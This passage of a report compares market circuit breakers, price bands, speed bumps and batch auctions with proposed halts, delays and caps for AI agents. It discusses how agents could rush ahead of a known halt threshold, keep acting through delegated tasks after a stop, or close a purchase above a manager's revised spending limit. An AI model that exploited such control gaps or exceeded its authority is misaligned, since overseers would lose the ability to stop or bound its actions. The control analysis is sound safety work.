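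Ordinary performance measures would not reveal the problem, since deliveries speed up and routine compliance remains perfect. To detect it, a supervisor would have to close a region and see whether vehicles stop. Han and Boyle propose a "control handoff", in which the supervisor tests a new restriction and gains the authority to use it before the old one loses its effect. They also propose a "revocability record" that lists the assumptions behind each restriction and the events that should prompt a new check. For the dispatch check, these events would include any new relay and any delegation of authority to send vehicles.

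These proposals bring back some of the need for prediction. Han and Boyle concede that the dispatch check is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, but knowing in advance is hard. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it shows how control could decay but not how often or how fast. In the earlier calculation, the decay would appear as a fall in *q*. If new dependencies reduced *q* from 0.9 to 0.2, the average value of the reversible deployment would fall from 53.6 to 15.8, below the 20 from full deployment.

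### What could entrench AI agents

Dependence between agents, as in the delivery network, is the most direct source of entrenchment. If one company's agent supplies prices to hundreds of others, switching it off also disrupts firms that never chose to rely on it. Loss of human skill is another source, since a company may keep the legal right to return to manual purchasing after the people who knew the suppliers have left. Shared protocols, the common rules agents use to exchange messages, could also entrench agents, because a firm that abandons a protocol on its own may lose contact with everyone still using it.

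Collingridge's account of older technologies makes these effects plausible, but it cannot show how large they are among AI agents. Trying to withdraw the agents would provide direct evidence. A company could switch off its purchasing agents for a day, count the other systems that fail, and time how long its staff take to place the same orders. If staff took longer from one year to the next, this would suggest that the agents were becoming more entrenched, even if they had caused no harm.

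### What reversibility costs

Keeping a system reversible can mean giving up benefits. Croy argues that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be at least as reasonable to choose a less flexible path. False alarms add to the loss. Suppose a false alarm ends a good deployment and forfeits the whole 100. If real warnings always come in time, the reversible deployment remains better than the full one until false alarms end nearly half of the good deployments. If only half of real warnings come in time, false alarms in 15% of good deployments are enough to remove the advantage. Han and Boyle would make restarting harder than stopping by requiring new evidence and independent approval. This is sensible after a real failure, but it prolongs the shutdown after a false alarm.

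Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A deployer who waits for better information about AI agents should likewise consider any lasting harm the agents might have prevented.

Keeping a deployment reversible may also discourage others from investing in it. A supplier has little reason to rebuild its ordering system around a customer's agents if the customer may withdraw them next month. If suppliers hold back, the agents are less useful even when nothing goes wrong. But the more suppliers invest, the harder the agents become to withdraw, so the customer has to give up either some of the benefit or some of the freedom to reverse.

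The deployer can reduce this conflict by promising how it will withdraw the agents instead of promising to keep them. Three months' notice, or compensation for wasted investment, would give the supplier some security. Emergency restrictions should be exempt from the notice period. Otherwise, the deployer would have to leave a harmful system running for three months after discovering the harm.

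## Automatic trading halts and price bands

An emergency restriction can take effect within seconds if its trigger is set in advance. American exchanges adopted such a rule in 1988, a year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. According to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, the committee that recommended the rule wanted a "time-out" to inhibit panic and publicize the shortage of buyers so that bargain hunters would come in. Researchers still disagree about whether this works. A halt gives frightened people time to think, but if they can see it coming, they also have a reason to sell before it starts.

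### Circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches

A circuit breaker automatically stops trading across a whole market when some measure, usually a share index, crosses a preset threshold. A price band allows a security to trade only at prices within a moving range. A kill switch stops one participant, or one class of AI agents, without stopping the others.

Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the European Union's securities regulator, also use "circuit breaker" for halts in one security, which are better called single-stock halts. They distinguish static thresholds, which measure a price change from a fixed price such as the previous day's close, from dynamic thresholds, which measure it from a recent price such as the last trade. A slow decline over several hours can cross a static threshold without crossing a dynamic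 one, while a mistyped order can move the price suddenly enough to cross only the dynamic threshold.

### The American rules, step by step

The American circuit breaker has static thresholds. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes how it works. Before trading opens, a data system calculates three levels, at 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close of the S&P 500. If the index closed at 4,000, the levels are 3,720, 3,480 and 3,200. From 9:30 a.m. the system receives a new index value every second. When the index reaches the 7% level, each exchange halts the shares it lists, and trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall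 of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

Each share reopens through an auction, in which its exchange gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at one price. CME does not receive the stock market's automatic messages, so its staff join a conference call with the stock exchanges and halt index futures by hand. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

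After the flash crash, regulators approved a rule called limit up-limit down, which sets price bands for individual shares. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, each band is centred on the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and its edges lie 5%, 10% or 20% away, with a separate formula for very cheap shares. If a share has averaged $100 and has a 5% band, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the best quotes are still at or beyond an edge after 15 seconds, trading in that share halts for five minutes. Because the band follows the average, a share that slides from $100 to $80 over an afternoon may never halt. A sudden sale at a penny, like those of 6 May 2010, would fall far outside the band.

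Bands can disrupt arbitrage when many shares move at once, because an arbitrageur trading an index fund against the fund's underlying shares cannot complete the trade if some of those shares have halted. American shares and exchange-traded funds moved violently on 24 August 2015, when the bands were already in force, and again at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Moise (2023) used the pandemic as a stress test and found that halts under the bands interfered with trading and fragmented the market.

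### Two circuit breakers that failed

The exchanges first set their thresholds in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies. In 1988 the thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points, or 12% and 19%. A fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises, so every year a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger the circuit breaker, although nobody had decided to make it more sensitive. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by October a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%.

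The Dow fell that far at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day with the index down 7.2%. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The MWCB Working Group reports a consensus that the thresholds were too low, and a belief that their closeness and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. In a study that Guillaumie and colleagues review, Goldstein and Kavajecz found that the halts did not calm the market, and that traders were reluctant to resubmit their expired orders the next day.

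In response, the exchanges moved the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These proved too high on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by about 9% without triggering a halt. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds as a pilot in 2012.

China's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after a year of extreme price movements. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% would close the market for the day. The index triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. It triggered both again on 7 January, and the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

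Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors who feared being unable to sell later may have rushed to sell before the market reached the threshold. This is plausible, but the market was already under stress, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

### How a halt can draw the price towards it

The tendency of a known halt threshold to make reaching it more likely is called the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive it from a model in which nobody panics. Two groups of investors disagree about how much a share will pay at the end of the day, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth:

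P = 1 / (w₁/V₁ + w₂/V₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the optimists' and pessimists' fractions of total wealth, and V₁ and V₂ are the prices each group would set if it were alone in the market. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the share at $100, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

A market closure for the rest of the day would stop optimists who have borrowed from selling if bad news arrived, and they might end the day owing more than their shares are worth. Investors in the model refuse to take any risk of this, so the optimists sell shares to repay all their loans before the closure. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will put all their wealth into them only at their own valuation. The price therefore drops to $98, although no news has arrived and the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth. A closure lowers the price most when pessimists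 own little of the wealth. If each group had owned half, the price would have started at $98.99 and dropped by less.

Investors foresee this drop, so the optimists begin to sell as the price nears the threshold, and their selling pushes it nearer. An earlier draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) gives figures for a threshold 5% below the opening price and a share whose underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%. Without a circuit breaker, the volatility of the price never exceeds about 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% three quarters of the way through. The effect is stronger early in the day because a closure then stops investors from trading for longer. The circuit breaker makes daily price ranges above 6.5% rarer but those between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

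The draft defines the magnet effect as an increase in the probability that the price will reach the threshold within a given time, such as 30 minutes, compared with the same market without a circuit breaker. Because of this effect, a regulator who chooses a threshold by counting how often prices fell by 5% in years without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often a 5% circuit breaker will halt trading.

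Two features of the draft limit how far its results apply. The closure it models lasts until the end of the day, so it is closer to the closures triggered by the 7% threshold in China or the 20% threshold in the United States than to a 15-minute pause. The main result also depends on optimists giving up all their loans. In a second version of the model, the share's value moves in steps of limited size, so an optimist can safely keep some debt through a closure. When optimists own 90% of the wealth in this version, the circuit breaker raises the price and lowers volatility, the opposite of the main result.

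Chen and his co-authors tested the published model on E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, where Chen teaches. The researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. These results agree with the model, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison of markets with and without a circuit breaker, because bad news alone can push an index down and make it more volatile.

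In the published paper, circuit breakers can leave investors as a whole better or worse off. A halt harms investors by preventing them from sharing risks, but it also prevents some of them from losing money on mistaken beliefs. The net effect depends on whether risk sharing or mistaken beliefs account for more of the trading.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The current US circuit breaker first halted the market in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 pushed the S&P 500 down past the 7% threshold on four days.

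| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group compared the halt days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Quoted prices moved more on the halt days than in either period, but soon after trading resumed they moved only about as much as on the other turbulent days. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so the halts had apparently not driven buyers and sellers away. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market "without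 causing harm".

The group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, reasoning that the index had kept falling after each halt and then stopped at levels unconnected with either threshold. This shows that the 13% threshold did not pull the index all the way down to it. It is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, because a magnet effect there would have appeared before the halt, as a faster fall than the market would otherwise have had. On three of the four days, there was hardly any trading before the halt to examine. Futures had already dropped to their overnight limit of 5%, and the share index reached 7% within the first six minutes of trading, including after just one second on 16 March.

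The SEC asked for the report, but the exchanges that wrote it also operate the circuit breaker. Their advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms. The report describes in detail how the halts worked, but its assessment of whether they were a good idea is less independent.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade body, also studied the same halts, using records of individual trades and quotes for shares on either side of the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500. Its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders had tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. However, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after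 a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* studies market-wide trading halts with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that experienced an event with the change in a group that did not. This can remove changes that would have happened anyway. Immediately after the market reopened, volatility rose, and so did the gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked. But trading volume rose too, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The researchers judge that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market. Because a market-wide halt stops trading in all American shares, the comparison group has to come from other times or places, and the result depends on how well that group matches the halted market.

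### Halts in single shares

European exchanges halt single securities instead of whole markets, which gives researchers many more cases to study. Guillaumie and colleagues studied 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments over nine months of 2016 and found 8,896 halts in 3,360 of them. After a halt, volatility was significantly lower, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The halts did not stop prices from reflecting new information. When a share's main exchange halted trading in it, trading also largely stopped on smaller venues that stayed open, because investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. They work for a regulator that issues guidance on halts but does not operate them, so they have less at stake than the exchanges.

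Only about half of the European venues examined publish the thresholds that trigger a halt, and the auctions that follow a halt end at a random moment. Traders cannot easily race towards a threshold they do not know. However, buyers may stay away if they cannot tell when trading will stop or for how long.

A halt in one share may also affect others. Brugler and Linton's *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) found that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share but can keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares in a falling market. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of American single-stock halts, examines the danger that arbitrageurs instead spread the disturbance from a halted share to related ones.

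### What could reconcile the evidence

The circuit breakers that failed had two thresholds close together, and the second closed the market for the day.

| Circuit breaker | First threshold | Second threshold | Effect of the second | Trading time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | About 7% | Closure for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closure for the day | 7 minutes |
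| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Never reached |

Chen and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so those with debts had good reason to sell at once. In March 2020, the next threshold was six points away and would have halted trading for only 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect near the 20% threshold, because the market has never come close enough to provide data. Three cases cannot prove the explanation, since the countries and years differ in many other ways, including central banks' promises of support in 2020.

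A fixed threshold also becomes tighter relative to usual price movements when volatility rises. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so a 7% fall was ten times the usual movement. In the first week of March, it moved by an average of 3.3% a day, so a 7% fall was about twice the usual movement. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, and thinks China, where volatility was already high, needed a wider threshold than the United States.

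The findings differ partly because the exchanges mostly compared the market after a halt with the market just before it, while Chen and colleagues studied the approach to the threshold. A circuit breaker could make trading more volatile as the market nears the threshold and still be followed by calm. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak pointed out that if the threshold itself raised volatility beforehand, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the halt appear to fix a problem that the circuit breaker had caused.

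Brogaard and Roshak avoided this error because the SEC introduced single-stock halts for one group of shares at a time, so they could compare shares that had halts with shares that did not yet have them. They found no sign of a magnet effect. Traders with good information held back as the threshold approached, and extreme price movements became rarer and milder. However, Guillaumie and colleagues also review studies of exchanges in Taiwan, India and South Korea that did find prices or trading accelerating towards a limit.

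A regulator could test whether a market-wide circuit breaker itself adds to volatility by varying its threshold at random each day, within a range that traders know. If volatility rose near the threshold wherever it was set that day, the threshold would be the likely cause. If volatility depended only on how far prices had fallen, the likely cause would be the news behind the fall.

### Halts for AI agents

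Central banks have begun to consider halts for AI agents that trade. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents reacted similarly to the same event, they could make a crisis worse. She asked whether markets would need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also doubted that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes, which strengthens the case for automatic measures.

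Breeden raised this as a matter for research and did not propose a rule. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations meant to show which features of AI agents lead them to herd. Such simulations could also run the same agents with and without a halt threshold, a comparison no stock exchange has been able to make for a market-wide circuit breaker.

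In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind sketch circuit breakers for a whole economy of AI agents. They worry that many agents working together could acquire abilities and cause harms that no single agent could. The mildest level of their circuit breaker would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents could send requests, while the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, the system would resume full operation only when somebody had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

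A graduated response should weaken the magnet effect, because an agent that expects slower service has less reason to rush to act beforehand than one that expects a complete stop. The condition for restarting could be a bigger problem. A stock market reopens after 15 minutes even if nobody understands what happened. The CFTC and SEC staffs needed almost five months to explain the flash crash, so agents that had to wait for an explanation could stay switched off for a long time. An operator could shorten the wait by restarting the agents in stages while the investigation continues, with low limits at first on what each agent may do.

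A halt on agents also has to reach everything the agents have started. Unlike a share, an agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, which may continue after the first one stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated task, and they ask for procedures that let agents resume safely if the halt was a mistake. They list the parts of such a scheme but offer no thresholds and report no experiments, so somebody would still have to build and test it.

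### What could play the part of the price

An exchange can run a circuit breaker because a share index is public and changes every second. A fall in the index also means a loss for shareholders, so the exchange is measuring something close to the harm. Agents that book travel, write software or manage supplies have no equivalent number. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several measures, which the table lists alongside the rate of disputed actions. Each of these measures could miss a serious failure or respond to a harmless event.

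| Measure | A harmless event that could trigger a halt | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents per minute | A popular sale | A few very large mistaken payments |
| Share of a resource held by one group of agents | The growth of a useful service | The same error in many small groups |
| Rate at which agents create new tools | A major software release | Misuse of an existing tool |
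| Volatility of the prices agents pay | Real news about supplies | The deletion of valuable records |
| Share of actions that users dispute | A failure at one supplier | Losses that users discover weeks later |

The rate of disputed actions comes closest to measuring harm, but it may be known too late to stop a cascade, in which each failure sets off others. The number of transactions is available immediately, but it measures activity rather than harm. A fixed limit on that number would also repeat the mistake of the points thresholds of the 1990s, because the count would rise as more people used agents, making the circuit breaker easier to trip every month. Measuring transactions per agent would avoid this problem.

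A threshold based on the number of transactions could create an especially strong magnet effect. Suppose agents know that a pause begins at 10,000 transactions a minute, and the count has reached 9,500. Each agent with unfinished business has a reason to complete it immediately, and every hurried transaction raises the count. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring system's details from the agents, much as half of the European venues keep their thresholds secret. Another option is to change what triggers the halt. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt that depends on the price's volatility instead of its level reduces the magnet effect. Chen likewise advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly, instead of relying on price alone.

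A halt that depends on several measures together would be harder to trigger by accident. The MWCB Working Group similarly preferred the S&P 500 to the price of any one traded product, because a brief shortage of buyers can distort a single price. It also recommended that another organisation calculate the index independently as a backup. A combined index for AI agents would need the same kind of backup, and its operator would have to collect data from sources other than the agents' own reports.

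People can also use their judgement to stop a system, without a set threshold. Financial supervisors already suspend trading in a share when they suspect insider dealing or manipulation. Such a suspension can address harms that don't show up in an index, and traders can't rush to trade before a known threshold is reached. But it takes time, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to accept the consequences of stopping. In March 2020, CME's staff were already on the call and knew exactly what to do, but they still needed about a minute, which could be too long if AI agents' losses were growing quickly.

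## Deliberate delays and batch trading

If staff need a minute to stop a fast system, its operator can give them time by slowing it down. Trading venues already use speed bumps, which are deliberate and usually very short delays on orders. The best-studied ones last at most three milliseconds (thousandths of a second), far too short for a person to notice that anything is wrong. They are meant to change which of two computers acts first. A waiting period that gives someone time to understand a transaction before it takes effect has to be thousands of times longer. The success or failure of speed bumps is therefore weak evidence about how well waiting periods would work, though waiting periods could cause some of the same problems.

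### Protecting a stale quote

A quote is stale when prices elsewhere have moved and nobody has updated it yet. A trader who notices first can trade against it for an almost certain profit. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). According to *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017), the exchange does not delay its own automatic repricing of "pegged" orders, which are hidden orders whose price follows the best prices on all American exchanges.

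Suppose the best prices elsewhere are $10.00 to sell at and $10.02 to buy at, and an investor has a pegged order on IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint, $10.01. Both prices then fall by two cents. IEX needs 300 microseconds to receive the new prices and reprice the order, but a fast trader's sell order arrives after 150. Without a speed bump, the trader sells at $10.01, buys the shares back elsewhere at $10.00 and makes $10. A speed bump of 350 microseconds delays the sell order until 500 microseconds after the price change, when the investor's order has already moved to $9.99.

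The exemption is essential because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who arrives first. If a market maker has to send its cancellation of a stale quote through the same speed bump, the cancellation and the fast trader's order both arrive 350 microseconds later, and whichever was ahead is still ahead. Randomizing a delay that applies to everyone doesn't help much either, because traders can send many copies of an order and hope that one gets a short delay. If delays are spread evenly between one and three milliseconds, a single order waits 2 milliseconds on average, but the fastest of nine copies waits an average of only 1.2.

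### How common the races are

Ordinary exchange records show only the winner of a race for a stale quote, so they cannot show that there was a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) detected races using London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade or cancel. They had 2.2 billion messages covering 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

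Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms had over 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on every £100,000, and that ending them would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, but this figure is less certain because it extends results from one exchange to all others.

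### Replacing speed with price

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blame speed races between traders on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive. They propose frequent batch auctions instead, in which the exchange collects orders for an interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

Suppose a buyer has a stale order for 1,000 shares at up to $10.01 after their value has fallen to $9.99, and two fast traders each want to sell the buyer 1,000 shares. On a continuous exchange, the first trader to arrive gets $10.01. In a batch auction, both traders' orders arrive in the same interval, so they have to compete on price. If one asks for $10.00 and the other $9.99, the buyer pays no more than $10.00. The buyer may also have time to cancel before the auction. A lead of 100 microseconds matters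 only when the news arrives so late in the interval that the faster trader can submit an order before it ends and the slower one can't. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, this happens about one time in 1,000.

In a 2013 draft, Budish and colleagues suggested a batch interval of one second. They also explained that quotes so often become stale because prices that move together over human timescales stop doing so over the shortest ones. In a letter to the CFTC, they argued that batching would attract more orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. They inferred this from their theory, and an interval of a tenth of a second would still be too short for anyone to investigate a crash. Speed bumps have spread more widely than batch trading because, as *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) points out, an exchange can add one without overhauling its trading systems.

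### A delay that may have moved costs to other exchanges

On 21 September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Market makers could avoid the delay when posting or cancelling quotes if they paid a higher fee and offered a minimum number of shares.

The exemption let fast market makers on Alpha react to trades on other exchanges. Suppose three exchanges, including Alpha, each show 1,000 shares for sale at $20.00, and a pension fund sends each one an order for 1,000 shares at the same time. The orders to the other two exchanges fill immediately. A fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades, infers that a large buyer is active, and cancels its quote before the fund's order to Alpha gets through the delay. The fund has to buy its last 1,000 shares at, say, $20.01.

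Chen, Foley and colleagues compared trading across Canada's four main exchanges before and after the change.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | +0.24 cents |
| Gap that traders actually paid | +0.17 cents |
| Market makers' losses to better-informed traders on the other three exchanges | +0.21 to 0.31 cents |
| Shares displayed at the best price | +17% |
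| Volume that had to trade beyond the best price | +1.7 percentage points |

The market displayed more shares, but large buyers found them harder to get. Slower market makers also did worse on Alpha than on a rival exchange, CX-2.

Alpha had changed its fees on the same day, which makes the cause harder to identify. But CX-2 had almost the same fees, and market makers' results on the two exchanges were nearly identical whenever Alpha had no exempt orders. The added costs were concentrated in shares with few orders near the best price, where a market maker gains most from being able to withdraw. This pattern had not appeared on earlier exchanges that adopted such fees without a speed bump.

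The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by contrast, found no evidence that the redesign changed trading costs across the market, or that it drew many small investors' orders away from exchanges with conventional fees. Alpha introduced the delay for every share at once, so neither study could compare delayed and undelayed shares on the same exchange. Chen, Foley and colleagues show convincingly how the exemption could harm other traders, but the size of the harm is still disputed. TSX (2023) reports that by November 2023 the exchange had replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond. Large investors can handle a fixed delay more easily because they can send Alpha's part of an order a millisecond early.

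American regulators have also hesitated over delays that apply only to some orders. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a 350-microsecond delay with an exemption for approved market makers. The SEC's staff approved it in October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later. The consultancy Greenwich, which thinks such delays make sense, reports that the SEC never approved the plan. Greenwich believes the main obstacle was that brokers would have had to respect the exchange's quotes even though the delay discriminated against some traders.

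### Waiting periods for AI agents

Proposals to slow AI agents mostly aim to give people time to understand. People take minutes to days over decisions that agents can make in milliseconds (*Beyond the Sum*, 2025). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, an idea it credits to Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). It also lists clearance periods, during which a person could cancel a deal that agents from two organisations have made. The report gives no length for either measure and no test of how well either works.

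In one of their examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. With a clearance period, the manager could cancel the deal. The marketplace could also check the agent's authority again when the period ends, which would catch the error even if the manager were unavailable.

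### How long the delay must be

To stop one particular transaction, a delay must last at least as long as the whole response. Slowing a cascade takes less, because each new round of transactions has to wait as well. Suppose that losses double with every round of agents' reactions, and that a round takes *r* seconds without a delay. A delay of *d* seconds lengthens the doubling time to *r* + *d*. If a response takes τ seconds and people can bear losses growing *M*-fold in the meantime, the shortest sufficient delay is:

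d = τ / log₂M − r

The table assumes that a round takes half a second and that people can bear 100-fold growth.

| Who responds | Response time | Delay needed to stop a given transaction | Delay needed to contain the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Person on duty who knows what to do | 1 minute | 1 minute | 8.5 seconds |
| Person who must first study the case | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
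| Manager away for the weekend | 60 hours | 60 hours | 9 hours |

The response times are assumed, but the comparison also holds for other response times. If an automated monitor detects the problem, it could contain this cascade with a delay that most shoppers would never notice. A person investigating an unfamiliar failure needs a delay long enough to rule out many kinds of rapid trade. A 350-microsecond speed bump would lengthen each half-second round by less than 0.1%.

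A longer delay does not reduce the amount of checking needed. If a marketplace handles 600 transactions a minute and each takes one minute to review, it needs 600 reviewers, whether the waiting period lasts ten minutes or a day. Reid and colleagues warn that people faced with too many requests start approving them automatically. An automated monitor would therefore have to select the few transactions worth a person's attention. Delays also do not limit how many transactions agents start. An operator can copy an agent almost instantly, so a thousand delayed agents may still do a lot of damage when their waiting periods end.

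The monitor has to see each transaction when the agent makes it, before it takes effect. But if rival traders can see it too, they may exploit the delay, as market makers did on Alpha. A supplier that saw a large purchase waiting to clear could raise its prices before the buyer's next order.

### When a delay makes swings larger

Reid and colleagues expect mandatory delays to damp feedback loops. In one of their examples, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer, the insurer raises its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer. A delay would slow this cycle, but it could also make each swing larger. While the first 10,000 switches wait to take effect, the insurer sees no new customers and keeps its price low, which attracts another 10,000 agents. The insurer then gains 20,000 customers, when without the delay it would have raised its price after the first 10,000.

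The marketplace could avoid this by telling the insurer how many switches are waiting. A batch auction would go further by setting the price from everyone's demand at once. If the insurer could take only 5,000 customers at the current price and more wanted to switch, the auction would raise the price until the insurer could accept everyone who still wanted to switch. Batch auctions would work best for standard products such as electricity or computing time, because an auction can't set a common price when agents negotiate a different contract with each supplier.

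### Rivals and attackers that do not wait

A deployer that delays its own agents may lose business to competitors that don't. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a day and gains $2 on each, and that waiting a minute loses 5% of them to faster rivals. The delay then costs $100 a day. If it reliably prevents a $50,000 mistake, it is worthwhile when that mistake would otherwise happen more than once every 500 days. If rivals become faster and take half the purchases, the cost rises to $1,000 a day, and the delay is worthwhile only if the mistake would otherwise happen more than once every 50 days. Competition can lead a careful deployer to drop a delay even though the danger hasn't changed.

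Reid and colleagues describe the same pressure among agents that share a limited resource, and conclude that voluntary restraint fails because less careful rivals take what the careful ones leave unused. A marketplace could impose the delay on everyone, but agents could then trade elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that owners of the most capable agents may gain more from speed than fast traders do in today's markets, so they would have good reason to leave. When Alpha introduced its delay, its share of Canadian trading fell from just under 15% to about 4% within a week, but recovered to 8–9% by December. Chen, Foley and colleagues think market makers were unwilling to pay the new fees, so the delay alone may not explain the fall.

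Attackers are a harder problem because they can exploit the delay itself. Someone with stolen credentials can start a transfer on a Friday night so that the waiting period ends before staff return. If a security agent also has to wait ten minutes before blocking those credentials, an attacker who starts one payment a second can start 600 more in that time. Blocks and cancellations should take effect immediately, while payments wait. But if sellers could cancel freely, they could back out of a sound deal whenever the price rose, much as Alpha's market makers withdrew their quotes. The marketplace could freeze a disputed deal at its agreed price until someone reviews it, so that sellers gain nothing from a false alarm.

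## Limits checked before each action

Unlike a delay, a cap limits how much an agent can commit, even if no one predicted what might go wrong. If a purchasing agent's account has a total spending limit of $5,000, a software fault, a mistyped instruction or a thief with the agent's password can cost the deployer no more than that in payments.

Stock markets apply caps through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. Limiting the size of each order is not enough. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but in two minutes the program sends 120,000 of them, worth $720 million. An exposure limit caps the total loss or commitment that a participant can build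 up. With a limit of $1 million, the broker's system would reject the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

A cap on the amount committed to a trade also caps a buyer's loss, because a buyer can lose no more than it paid. It is only a rough cap on the loss for someone who sells borrowed shares. They can lose more than the sale brought in, because the price may rise without limit before they buy the shares back.

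### The checks that trading rules require

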